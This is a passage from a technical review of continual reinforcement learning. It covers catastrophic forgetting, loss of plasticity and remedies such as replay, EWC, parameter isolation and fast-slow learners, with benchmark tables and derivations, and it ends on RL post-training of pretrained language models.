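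Agents gained surprisingly little from having seen a task before. Forward transfer for fine-tuning fell from 0.32 over the first ten tasks to 0.08 over the second ten, which repeated the first ten. For PackNet it fell from 0.21 to 0.17. This may be partly because SAC starts each task with an empty buffer and fills it with data from random actions, so it relearns from poor data even when its network still contains the skill. When the researchers kept the buffer or let the current policy collect the first data, transfer from a task to itself improved. They also suggest that the network had lost some of its ability to learn.

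These figures are not directly comparable with newer ones. According to *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022), *Continual World* used the first version of its robot tasks, which had faults in the reward function that a second version corrected.

*CORA* shows how much the ranking of methods depends on the benchmark. Its Atari sequence has six games, with 50 million frames on each, and goes through them five times. Its MiniHack sequence has 15 navigation tasks based on the game NetHack. The forgetting scores below measure losses on earlier tasks as a fraction of the best return, multiplied by ten.

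| Sequence | No protection | EWC | CLEAR (replay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 5.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Procgen | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| MiniHack | 2.8 | – | 0.9 |

EWC forgot least on Atari but was no better than an unprotected agent on Procgen. CLEAR, which trains on stored experience as well as new, did well in every row, but it failed to learn a Procgen game that the other methods learned, and it struggled with the later MiniHack tasks. *CORA* also includes household chores in a realistic simulator, where the agents usually learned something in the first task of a sequence and almost nothing afterwards, so their forgetting scores mean little.

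### Networks that stop learning

Slow learning late in a sequence may be a separate failure, loss of plasticity. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares fine-tuning on similar robot-arm tasks with an agent that starts every task with new random weights. On one task sequence, this agent had a forgetting score of 0.80, against 0.48 for fine-tuning (lower is better). Fine-tuning had less to forget because it learned less from each task than a new network did, as its forward transfer of −0.29 shows. Both agents ended with a success rate below 0.1.

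That comparison with a new network is the core of the definition that Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) propose in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey. In simplified form, it is

$$C = c_T(\theta_{\text{old}}) - c_T(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

$c_T(\theta_{\text{old}})$ is the error on task $T$ after training that began from the weights left by earlier tasks, and $c_T(\theta_{\text{new}})$ is the error after the same training from random weights. A positive $C$ means the old network learns worse than a new one. The formula does not include performance on earlier tasks, so an agent that forgets everything at each switch and starts again has perfect plasticity.

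Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used such an agent as the baseline in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Rainbow played five Atari games in a cycle, with 20 million frames on each, and kept its weights and replay buffer from game to game. The baseline for each later visit was the learning curve from the first visit to that game, which an agent that only forgot would follow again. In most games, Rainbow fell further below this curve with each visit, and eventually it stopped improving at all during a visit. The two-weight network, by contrast, got better with every return to task A.

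Some of these experiments ran for 50 days and two billion frames, so the averages cover only five runs. The paper presents the results as a demonstration that agents can fail this way. The amount of change also mattered. When Rainbow cycled through versions of a single game, it clearly lost plasticity in Breakout. In Freeway it recovered faster on later visits and beat its earlier scores, and in Space Invaders it kept performing well in all versions but one.

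Dohare and colleagues found the same decline when they used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk. They changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. Averaged over 100 runs, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse after each one. When they kept the friction constant, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by step 20 million the robot failed in every episode. The agent lost the skill and could not regain it, even though there was no second task to interfere with the first.

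*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) notes that an agent that stops improving may also have stopped exploring, so a poor learning curve alone does not prove that the network is at fault. To illustrate loss of plasticity without this complication, the paper uses policies saved during 200 million frames of one Atari game. The network must predict the value of states under each saved policy in turn, from a fixed dataset, so it has nothing to explore.

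Dohare and colleagues removed exploration too, by testing networks on sequences of image-recognition tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of image apart, and later tasks were no harder than early ones. The networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly in the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model or worse. In another test, a network learned 100 kinds of image, five more at a time, with the old ones still in its training data. With up to 40 kinds, it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but by 100 kinds it was 5% less accurate. Early on, the benefit of past training outweighed the loss of plasticity, so a short experiment can easily miss that loss.

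### Suspected causes

Abbas and colleagues examined Rainbow's network while it played the game Alien. Its weights changed less on each visit to the game, even though its prediction error stayed large, because the gradients that drive the changes were shrinking. Fewer and fewer of the network's units were active. These units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input is negative for every example, its output and the gradient for its incoming weights are always zero, so those weights stop changing however large the error is.

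Inactive units may be more a symptom of lost plasticity than a cause. Klein and colleagues describe several other changes that accompany the loss, including growing weights and features that become too similar to distinguish different states. Value learning may contribute to the weight growth. As an agent improves, its returns rise, so the network must predict larger values. Large errors on these targets produce large gradients, which enlarge the weights and make further training less stable.

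Klein and colleagues find overwhelming evidence that changing data are involved, but the studies they review disagree about which change matters. Some point to changing targets, because value estimates depend on other estimates that keep changing. Others argue that new targets mainly cause forgetting, and that new inputs do more harm to plasticity because they force the network to relearn its features. *SingularClip* (2026) reviews more recent theories, including one in which training enters regions of weight space that gradient descent cannot easily leave.

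How often the agent updates its network also matters. The original DQN makes one update for every four steps in the environment. More frequent updates should let an agent learn more from each experience, but they often make it perform worse. Klein and colleagues conclude that frequent updates amplify the loss of plasticity but do not cause it on their own, since agents with standard settings lose plasticity too. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with four updates per step, the loss was greatest very early in training and noise in the observations made it worse. An agent can therefore lose some of its ability to learn long before it starts a second task.

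Plasticity loss may also depend on how abruptly the task changes. Almost all of these studies switch tasks suddenly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports less loss when tasks changed gradually, and also when intermediate steps were inserted between abrupt tasks. A network controlling a gripper that wears out over a year may therefore lose less plasticity than one trained on a benchmark that switches abruptly between games.

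### What keeps a network able to learn

Dohare and colleagues found that L2 regularisation, a standard technique that pulls all weights slightly towards zero during training, kept an ant trained with PPO walking through repeated changes of friction. In the constant-friction test, however, the weights became so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour. Their own method, continual backpropagation, gives a tiny fraction of the least-used units new random weights at every step. It performed best overall when combined with slight L2 regularisation, but was very sensitive to its settings without it.

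Abbas and colleagues instead changed the network's units so that each passes on both the positive part of its input and the positive part of that input's negative, a design called CReLU. One of the two is active unless the input is exactly zero, so gradients keep flowing. This helped Rainbow keep learning as the games changed.

Klein and colleagues conclude that general regularisation techniques often work better than methods designed specifically for plasticity, but findings on individual techniques conflict. In the image experiments by Dohare and colleagues, normalisation, dropout and the optimiser Adam all worsened the loss of plasticity. But several studies in Klein and colleagues' survey find that layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer, helps.

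*Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared many of the fixes in a single environment that needs little compute. The agent walks through a grid world, sees only the nearby cells and collects mushrooms. Every 250,000 steps, without warning, the mushrooms in one region become harmful and some of those in the other become valuable. Over 10 million steps, DQN got slightly worse and PPO much worse. When the researchers froze the weights halfway, both agents' performance dropped further, because they could collect mushrooms only in the region that was good at the time of the freeze. The agents whose weights weren't frozen were therefore still learning, though poorly.

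| Fix | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pull weights towards their starting values | Helped | Prevented the loss |
| Pull weights towards zero | No significant gain | Largely prevented the loss |
| Shrink weights and add small random changes | No significant gain | Largely prevented the loss |
| CReLU | Helped | Not tested |
| Reset inactive units | Helped | Not tested |

All the agents already used layer normalisation, and the averages cover 30 runs. None of the fixes brought an agent close to the performance of a search program that sees the whole map, but a recurrent version of PPO came very close and lost no plasticity. Even adding a running average of recent rewards to the input helped both agents. A few bad mushrooms lower that average, so the agent can detect that the regions have switched. Part of what looked like a learning problem was therefore missing information. The recurrent agent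 still did worse after the researchers froze it, so memory reduced the need to relearn but didn't remove it.

Tang and colleagues also built a version in which the tasks never repeat. When the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and a new one with a different colour and reward replaces it. All the PPO agents, including the recurrent ones, stopped improving early and stayed well below the search programs.

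### Where the cures conflict

Many remedies for one failure make the other worse:

| | To prevent forgetting | To preserve plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after a task | Hold them near the values that solved it | Pull them towards zero or their starting values |
| Units the current task does not use | Leave them alone | Give them new random weights |
| Start of a new task | Continue from the old network | Reset part or all of the network |

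After training on A, the two-weight network has weights (0.5, 0.5). If a penalty pulls the weights back towards these values as strongly as B's error pulls them away, training on B stops at (−0.25, 0.5). The output is then 0.25 on A and −0.25 on B, so the network does neither task properly. Resetting the weights to zero before B lets the network learn B perfectly, but its output on A ends at −1 instead of −0.5, further from the correct value of 1. *Continual World* shows the same trade-off at full size. Its plain L2 penalty, which pulls weights towards the old solution rather than zero, reduced forgetting from 0.73 to 0.02 but lowered forward transfer from 0.20 to −0.71.

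Continual backpropagation replaces only the units that contribute least, but it judges their contribution on current data. In a warehouse that handles bottles only in December, the units used for bottles may contribute little by July, and the method could overwrite them. Dohare and colleagues measured how well the networks learned new tasks and, in the test with 100 kinds of image, kept the old images in the training data, so their experiments cannot show how often such overwriting happens.

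## Experiments with methods against forgetting

Mixing all the tasks throughout training largely prevented forgetting in the parking study, but with this joint training, the warehouse has to keep boxes for practice long after customers stop ordering them. If its engineers also retrain the robot from scratch on every task so far whenever a new one arrives, ten tasks take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 rounds of training instead of ten.

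Methods against forgetting keep a limited amount of information from earlier training: some old experience, a record of which weights mattered, the weights themselves, or a second network. Most of them reduce forgetting, so the harder questions are how much memory and computation they need and how much they slow new learning.

### Replaying stored experience

PPO cannot simply use the replay buffer that protected SAC's parking skill, because its update is on-policy. If an old policy turned left at a junction 80% of the time and the current one does so 20% of the time, the old records contain four times as many left turns as the current policy would make. An algorithm can correct for this by weighting each record by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 0.25 for a left turn and 4 for a right turn. But the ratios multiply along a sequence of decisions. After ten right turns the weight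 is $4^{10}$, about a million, so one unusual record can dominate an update.

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, found a way to keep these ratios under control. Their method, CLEAR, has four steps:

1. Copies of the network play the current task. The buffer stores their experience, along with the action probabilities and value estimates that the network gave at the time.
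2. Half of each training batch is new experience, and half is a random draw from the buffer.
3. V-trace, a correction with capped ratios, supplies the value targets.
4. On the replayed half, two penalties hold the network's action probabilities and value estimates close to the stored ones.

If $\mu$ is the old policy, $\pi_\theta$ the current one and $h_t$ the network's internal state, the V-trace target is

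$$v_s = V(h_s) + \sum_{t=s}^{s+n-1}\gamma^{t-s}\Big(\prod_{i=s}^{t-1}c_i\Big)\rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)\big), \qquad \rho_t = \min\Big(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid h_t)}\Big)$$

The factors $c_i$ are the same ratios with their own cap. With both caps at 1, ten right turns have a weight of 1 instead of a million, but the target then describes a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one.

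The penalty on action probabilities is

$$L_{\text{clone}} = \sum_a \mu(a \mid h_s)\,\ln\frac{\mu(a \mid h_s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid h_s)}$$

This is the KL divergence on old experience that limits forgetting in the bound by Luo and colleagues. It also keeps the ratios near 1, which makes the V-trace correction less noisy.

The main experiment cycled through three tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game worlds. The scores are average rewards over all of training, with three runs for each method.

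| Training | Finding objects | Collecting in rooms | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| All tasks together | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| In sequence, no protection | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| In sequence, CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without the two penalties | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with replayed experience only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

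CLEAR reached 97%, 91% and 88% of the joint-training scores, while the unprotected agent reached 53% to 57%. Joint training did no worse than separate networks, so these three tasks hardly conflict. The experiment therefore shows that CLEAR prevents overwriting, but not how well it works when tasks conflict strongly.

Rolnick and colleagues tested whether the growing buffer slowed new learning by inserting a fourth task at different points in the cycle. CLEAR learned it about equally well wherever it came. An agent that trained only on replayed experience learned it worse the later it came, probably because the new task made up too little of the buffer, as with Perfect Memory in *Continual World*. CLEAR avoids this by reserving half of every batch for new experience. The old tasks share the other half, so if there are ten, each gets about 5% of the batch.

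CLEAR's full buffer held 450 million of the 900 million training frames. That many grey frames of the size DQN uses would fill about 3.2 terabytes at one byte per pixel. A buffer of 5 million frames, or about 35 gigabytes, scored nearly as well, although some forgetting appeared. The small buffer works because it is always a uniform sample of all past experience. CLEAR gives each stretch of experience a random number and keeps those with the highest numbers. After ten equal tasks, a buffer with room for one task's data would hold a tenth of the data from each, whereas a buffer that discards the oldest records first would hold only data from the tenth task.

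CLEAR needs no information about which task is running or when it changes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) calls the fourth-task test unusually direct evidence that an agent can keep old skills and still learn new ones. It adds that the tasks came from a small family and that nobody tested what happens when old behaviour becomes wrong. Rolnick and colleagues expected trouble in that case. For example, if mechanics replace the warehouse robot's gripper, a penalty for departing from last year's actions will make it harder for the robot to adapt.

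### Replaying the past to a world model

An agent can also use old experience to train a model of the environment, like Drama's in the parking study. This experience can come from any policy, because the model learns only what follows each action. Drama still forgot, and *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such an agent needs a better choice of stored experience.

ARROW builds on DreamerV3, a strong model-based agent whose replay buffer in these experiments keeps the latest 524,288 observations. ARROW's buffer is the same size but split into two halves. One half keeps the latest observations, and the other keeps a uniform sample of all observations so far, stored in chunks of 512. Each training batch comes from one of the halves, chosen at random.

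The agents played six Atari games in sequence, with about 1.5 million frames on each. DreamerV3's buffer holds only a third of the data from one game, so data from that game are gone early in the next. At the end of the sequence, the long-term half of ARROW's buffer holds about 85 chunks from every game. The scores in the table are medians of five runs, scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is ARROW after training on that game alone.

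| Order of games | Measure | ARROW | DreamerV3 | SAC variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Forgetting | 0.115 | 2.263 | 0.192 |
| Original | Forward transfer | −0.190 | 0.612 | −0.273 |
| Original | Final average score | 0.553 | −0.029 | −0.010 |
| Reversed | Forgetting | 0.264 | 0.893 | 0.217 |
| Reversed | Forward transfer | −0.092 | −0.299 | −0.314 |
| Reversed | Final average score | 0.811 | 0.012 | −0.014 |

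DreamerV3 ended at the level of random play in both orders. It could lose more than 2 points because it had scored far above the reference in some games before forgetting them. The SAC variant had little to forget because it hardly learned the games.

Whether ARROW paid for its memory with slower learning depends on the row. DreamerV3 learned new games much faster in the original order and more slowly in the reversed one. A cleaner test varied the share of the buffer that ARROW gives to the long-term sample, in the original order:

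| Long-term share | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.341 | −0.087 |
| 50% | 0.115 | −0.190 |
| 75% | 0.019 | −0.470 |

More old data meant less forgetting but slower learning, although the results of single runs overlap considerably. The tradeoff was less favorable on six visual variants of CoinRun, which are much more alike than six different games. In the original order, DreamerV3 forgot more than ARROW (0.416 against 0.154) but finished with a higher average score (0.85 against 0.67). In the reverse order, ARROW had the higher average score (1.12 against 0.89).

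ARROW works without being told which game is running, but its training setup relied on advance knowledge of the games. Rewards in the six games differ by a factor of up to a thousand, so Alyahya and colleagues rescaled each game's rewards using results from earlier single-task runs. A robot that meets an unforeseen task has no such results. The researchers did not run CLEAR, saying that the smallest buffer in CLEAR's tests was about ten times the size of theirs, and they did not train an agent on all six games together.

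### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps no old experience. It asks how much the policy on an old task changes when the weights move, and penalises the moves that matter. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights after task A, and $\Delta$ a change to them. The natural measure of damage is again the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, averaged over the states of task A:

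$$D(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim A}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\theta^*+\Delta}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

For small changes, a short argument reduces this to a simple formula:

1. With no change the two policies are identical, so $D(0) = 0$.
2. A KL divergence is never negative, so $D$ has its minimum at 0 and its slope there is zero.
3. Only the curvature remains, which is the average of $-\nabla^2_\theta \ln \pi$. Because probabilities always add up to 1, this equals the average of $\nabla_\theta \ln\pi\,(\nabla_\theta \ln\pi)^\top$.

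The result is

$$D(\Delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln\pi\,(\nabla_\theta \ln\pi)^\top\big]$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information. A large entry on its diagonal marks a weight to which the policy is sensitive. EWC uses only the diagonal. As *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) writes it, the loss while learning task B is

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

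where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The network with two weights shows what the diagonal leaves out. Treat its output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The gradient of the log-probability of an output $y$ is then $(y - w \cdot x)\,x$, and since the squared error has an average of 1, $F = x x^\top$. For task A, with inputs (1, 1), this gives

$$F_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac12\Delta^\top F_A \Delta = \tfrac12(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)^2, \qquad \text{diagonal only: } \tfrac12(\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2)$$

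Under the full matrix, the weights can move as far as they like provided that their sum stays the same, which is exactly what task A requires. The diagonal version charges for every move, even when the two cancel out. Training on B from (0.5, 0.5) with $\lambda = 1$ leads to:

| Penalty | Final weights | Output on A (should be 1) | Output on B (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | −1 |
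| Diagonal | (−0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Full matrix | (−1, 2) | 1 | −1 |

Changing the penalty strength $\lambda$ does not fix the diagonal version. The second weight never moves, so the errors on A and B add up to 1.5 for any $\lambda$, and the penalty only affects how that total is split between them. This may partly explain why a penalty ten times as strong did not reduce forgetting in the parking study.

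Engineers accept the diagonal because it is much smaller than the full matrix. The full matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, as *Continual Learning* (2020) notes, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion numbers. The diagonal needs a million, plus a copy of the old weights. Keeping both for every task makes storage grow with each new task, unless engineers merge the penalties into one, as in the parking study.

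Estimating the diagonal takes little computation. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, 200 examples were enough for a standard set of small photographs. The outputs in the formula have to come from the network's own distribution. After training on A, the two-weight network makes no error, so the gradient for the correct answer is zero. Using the training targets would therefore make both weights appear unimportant, and the penalty would vanish.

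The original paper, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), added EWC to a DQN agent that played Atari games in sequence. The agent learned many games without catastrophic forgetting but scored lower than ten separate DQNs. The paper suggests that one reason may be that the Fisher diagonal only approximates how important each weight is. The approximation was still informative, since random changes to the weights harmed performance less when they were smaller for the weights it rated as important.

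Rolnick and colleagues later compared methods on a sequence of Atari games, giving every method the same network and the same time on each game. CLEAR did much better than EWC. On some games, even the agent with no protection against forgetting collected more reward over all of training than EWC did, because it quickly relearned each game when that game returned. EWC's protection against forgetting slows learning, as it did in *Continual World*. When tasks return often, an agent may do better to forget and relearn them.

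### A separate set of weights for each task

An agent can rule out forgetting by never changing the weights that an old task uses. Three designs do this in different ways:

- **Progressive networks** add a new network for each task. If every new network connects to all the earlier, frozen ones, ten tasks need ten networks and 45 sets of connections.
- **PackNet** stays within one network. After each task it removes the weights that contribute least, freezes the rest and gives the freed weights to the next task. The network never grows, but ten tasks have to share its capacity.
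- **MaskNet**, the method in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks*, leaves the underlying weights fixed and learns a mask for each task that determines how the network uses them. A new mask can start as a combination of old ones.

All three methods require the identity of the current task. In the two-weight network, an engineer could freeze the solution to A, (0.5, 0.5), and store a correction for B of (−1.5, 0). The network then gives the correct outputs, −1 on B with the correction on and 1 on A with it off. If the agent leaves the correction on during A by mistake, the output is −0.5, the same as if it had forgotten A.

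CKA-RL, which Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, builds on such corrections. The weights for task $k$ are

$$\theta_k = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\alpha_j v_j + v_k$$

$\theta_{\text{base}}$ holds the weights after the first task, which stay fixed. Each $v_j$ is the correction from an earlier task, and $v_k$ is the correction for the new task, which starts at zero. The agent learns $v_k$ and the shares $\alpha_j$, which are positive and add up to 1. One of the stored vectors is all zeros, so the agent can ignore the earlier corrections by giving that vector the whole share.

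Each correction vector has as many entries as the network has parameters. To limit storage, CKA-RL keeps at most five vectors for its Atari sequences and eight for its robot tasks. When it exceeds the limit, it replaces the two vectors with the most similar directions with their average. Hu and colleagues prove that this does little harm if the two are nearly parallel, but they also report that the vectors are almost at right angles, with cosines between −0.24 and 0.12. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.12, the average differs from each by about two-thirds of that length. Merging did not hurt on the Freeway sequence, where the score rose from 0.782 to 0.792, but the proof does not cover vectors this far from parallel.

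The agents learned three sequences, with a million steps per task: 20 simulated robot-arm tasks, ten versions of Space Invaders and eight versions of Freeway. Averaged over the three, the final scores were:

| Method | Each task with its own weights | The last policy on every task |
|---|---|---|
| New network for each task | 0.392 | 0.283 |
| Fine-tuning, with a copy saved after each task | 0.703 | 0.373 |
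| PackNet | 0.253 | 0.190 |
| CompoNet | 0.720 | 0.390 |
| CKA-RL | 0.750 | 0.397 |

CompoNet is a 2024 method that adds a module for each task and combines the outputs of earlier policies. The paper does not label the columns this way, but nothing else would explain the gap between them. The forgetting scores support this reading. Progressive networks cannot forget when the agent switches back to an old network, so their forgetting score of 0.36 on Freeway makes sense only if the test ran the newest network on the old tasks. CKA-RL's forgetting score there is 0.45, so it forgets a great deal without the right weights for each task.

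Fine-tuning and saving a copy, the simplest method in the table, is therefore competitive, with a score of 0.703. Copies of networks this small also take little storage. A control network with three layers of 256 units has roughly 140,000 weights and takes up about 0.6 megabytes, so a thousand tasks would fit in 0.6 gigabytes. The case for merging is stronger for larger networks. On the robot tasks, CKA-RL's forward transfer was −0.003, and its score of 0.46 was only a little above the 0.42 of new networks trained from scratch, so the old corrections hardly helped.

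### One network to learn and one to remember

A penalty or a frozen weight gets in the way of new learning because the same network has to learn and remember. Progress and Compress, which Schwarz and colleagues published in 2018, divides the work between two networks:

1. A fast network learns the new task without restrictions, and can read the features of a slow network, which stays frozen.
2. The slow network then learns to imitate the fast one by policy distillation, while an EWC penalty protects its older skills.
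3. The fast network is free for the next task.

The total size stays constant, and the agent needs no stored experience. But step 2 still has the weakness of the diagonal penalty. In the two-weight example, the fast network would learn B perfectly, but the slow network would still end at (−0.25, 0.5), because the penalty would hold it near (0.5, 0.5) while it was trained to imitate −1 on B. In the Atari comparison by Rolnick and colleagues, CLEAR did slightly better than Progress and Compress. They recommend methods like Progress and Compress when storing a buffer is not an option.

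FAME, the method in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, also has a fast learner and a slow one, the meta learner, but it protects old skills with stored data. When a task arrives, FAME briefly tests three starting points for the fast learner and continues from the best one: the fast learner's weights from the last task, the meta learner's policy or a new random network. Near the end of the task, it stores 1–2% of the fast learner's states and actions, and the meta learner then trains on the stored samples from all the tasks so far.

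The meta learner's policy $\tilde\pi$ should stay close to the final policy $\pi_i$ of every task $i$, on the states $s$ that $\pi_i$ visits:

$$\min_{\tilde\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_i}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big] \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_{\tilde\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi_i}\big[\ln\tilde\pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

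The two are equivalent because the KL divergence is the average of $\ln\pi_i - \ln\tilde\pi$, and $\ln\pi_i$ does not depend on $\tilde\pi$. FAME can therefore discard the old networks and keep only samples of their behavior. In the two-weight example, samples from A and B together lead to (−1, 2), which solves both tasks. Besides this KL version, FAME has another that uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the means and spreads of the two policies' actions.

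The robot experiments used three random sequences of ten tasks, with a million steps per task and ten runs:

| Method | Final success rate | Forward transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network for each task, no copies | 0.093 | 0.000 | 0.710 |
| PackNet | 0.491 | −0.194 | 0.000 |
| CompoNet | 0.612 | −0.089 | 0.000 |
| Progressive networks | 0.619 | −0.111 | 0.000 |
| FAME, KL version | 0.733 | 0.022 | 0.073 |
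| FAME, Wasserstein version | 0.767 | −0.003 | 0.023 |

Adding the final success rate to the forgetting score gives the average success rate right after training on each task. This is 0.80 for new networks. PackNet forgets nothing, so its average right after training must have been only 0.49, about 0.3 lower. FAME reached about 0.8 and kept nearly all of it, but it hardly learned faster than a new network, so in this experiment it preserved old skills without getting much help from them.

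FAME is partly a replay method, and it forgets more when it stores fewer samples. On small versions of three Atari games, cutting the stored samples from 12,000 to 4,000 per task raised forgetting from 0.72 to 0.93. The experiments do not test FAME beyond the point where its fixed-size buffer fills up, although the paper presents the fixed size as a reason why the method scales. FAME stores 10,000 steps per task in a buffer of 100,000 on the robot tasks, and 20,000 in a buffer of 200,000 on Space Invaders, and both sequences end after ten tasks. The meta learner also trains for longer as tasks accumulate, from 5,000 batches after the first robot task to 50,000 after the tenth. FAME requires known task boundaries, though a single network then performs all the tasks.

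### The same ten tasks in two papers

FAME and CKA-RL were both trained with PPO on the same ten versions of Space Invaders, for a million steps each, so these results come closest to a direct comparison.

| Method | CKA-RL paper: score | CKA-RL paper: forward transfer | FAME paper: score | FAME paper: forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network for each task | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
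| Fine-tuning, one network | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| PackNet | 0.23 | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Progressive networks | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| CKA-RL | 0.99 | 0.77 | – | – |
| FAME | – | – | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The scores of 0.99 and 0.96 do not show whether CKA-RL or FAME is better. CKA-RL uses separate weights for each version of the game, while FAME's score comes from one network, which is the harder test. The same difference probably explains the top row, where new networks score 0.63 if the researchers keep every copy and 0.10 if they keep only the last. Even without that difference, PackNet's scores in the two papers differ by 0.24, eight times the gap between CKA-RL and FAME. The FAME figures are also averages of only three runs, compared with ten for CKA-RL.

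Their other results are harder to compare. CKA-RL was trained on eight versions of Freeway, FAME on seven, and ARROW on six different Atari games with a different kind of agent. CKA-RL also went through the ten robot tasks of *Continual World* twice, while FAME's additional test went through them once. Both used the corrected second version of the tasks, so neither result is comparable with those of the original *Continual World* study.

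The two papers do agree on how hard these ten tasks are. New networks reached a success rate of about 0.39 right after training in the FAME paper and 0.42 in the CKA-RL paper. FAME finished at 0.37 in its KL version, progressive networks at 0.33 and PackNet at 0.29, with standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07. A method that only prevents forgetting can improve results only a little here, because a million steps per task were too few to learn most of the tasks. Neither paper includes results for one agent trained on all the tasks together, so it is unknown whether joint training would have passed 0.4.

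## Experiments on pretrained language and vision-language models

The agents in the last two sections mostly started from random weights, so they could forget only what the experimenters had taught them. A pretrained language model has already learned from a large body of text before reinforcement learning begins. Nobody has a full list of its abilities, and its pretraining data is too large to replay in every later training run. Post-training can therefore damage skills that no one thought to test. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about how much of this damage reinforcement learning causes.

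### Learning from given answers or from the model's own

In this setting the model is the policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and its action is the next token.

Supervised fine-tuning needs no reward. Trainers supply a finished answer $y^*$ to each prompt $x$, written by a person or another model, and training minimises $-\ln \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, which makes that particular answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers and a checker scores them, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution. Most of the studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which works like this:

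1. The model writes a group of $n$ answers $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ to the same prompt.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/\sigma_r$.
4. An update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

The objective, often with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, is to maximise

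$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \ln \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

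The two methods treat alternative solutions differently. If the task is to make 24 from four sixes, both 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 and 6 × 6 − 6 − 6 work, and a checker rewards both. If the supplied answer is the sum, supervised training lowers the probability of the other solution, even if the model originally gave it a higher probability.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. The sets include school science, text in photographs, geometry and pathology slides. Besides GRPO, they tried RLOO and ReMax, which differ from it mainly in what they subtract from the reward. In the table, forgetting is the average drop from a task's best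 score to its final score. MMLU-Pro is a general knowledge test not used in training.

| Training | Final accuracy, seven tasks | Forgetting | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | – | 47.5 |
| Supervised, in sequence | 54.0 | 10.4 | 30.6 |
| GRPO, in sequence | 60.0 | 2.3 | 48.3 |
| RLOO, in sequence | 59.6 | 2.1 | 45.1 |
| ReMax, in sequence | 53.9 | 3.8 | 35.4 |
| Supervised, all tasks mixed | 62.9 | – | 33.2 |

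GRPO came close to interleaved training without storing any old data. The last row also shows a limit of interleaved training, which protected the seven tasks from each other but did not protect general knowledge outside the mix. Reinforcement learning alone does not guarantee that protection either, since ReMax lost 12 points on MMLU-Pro.

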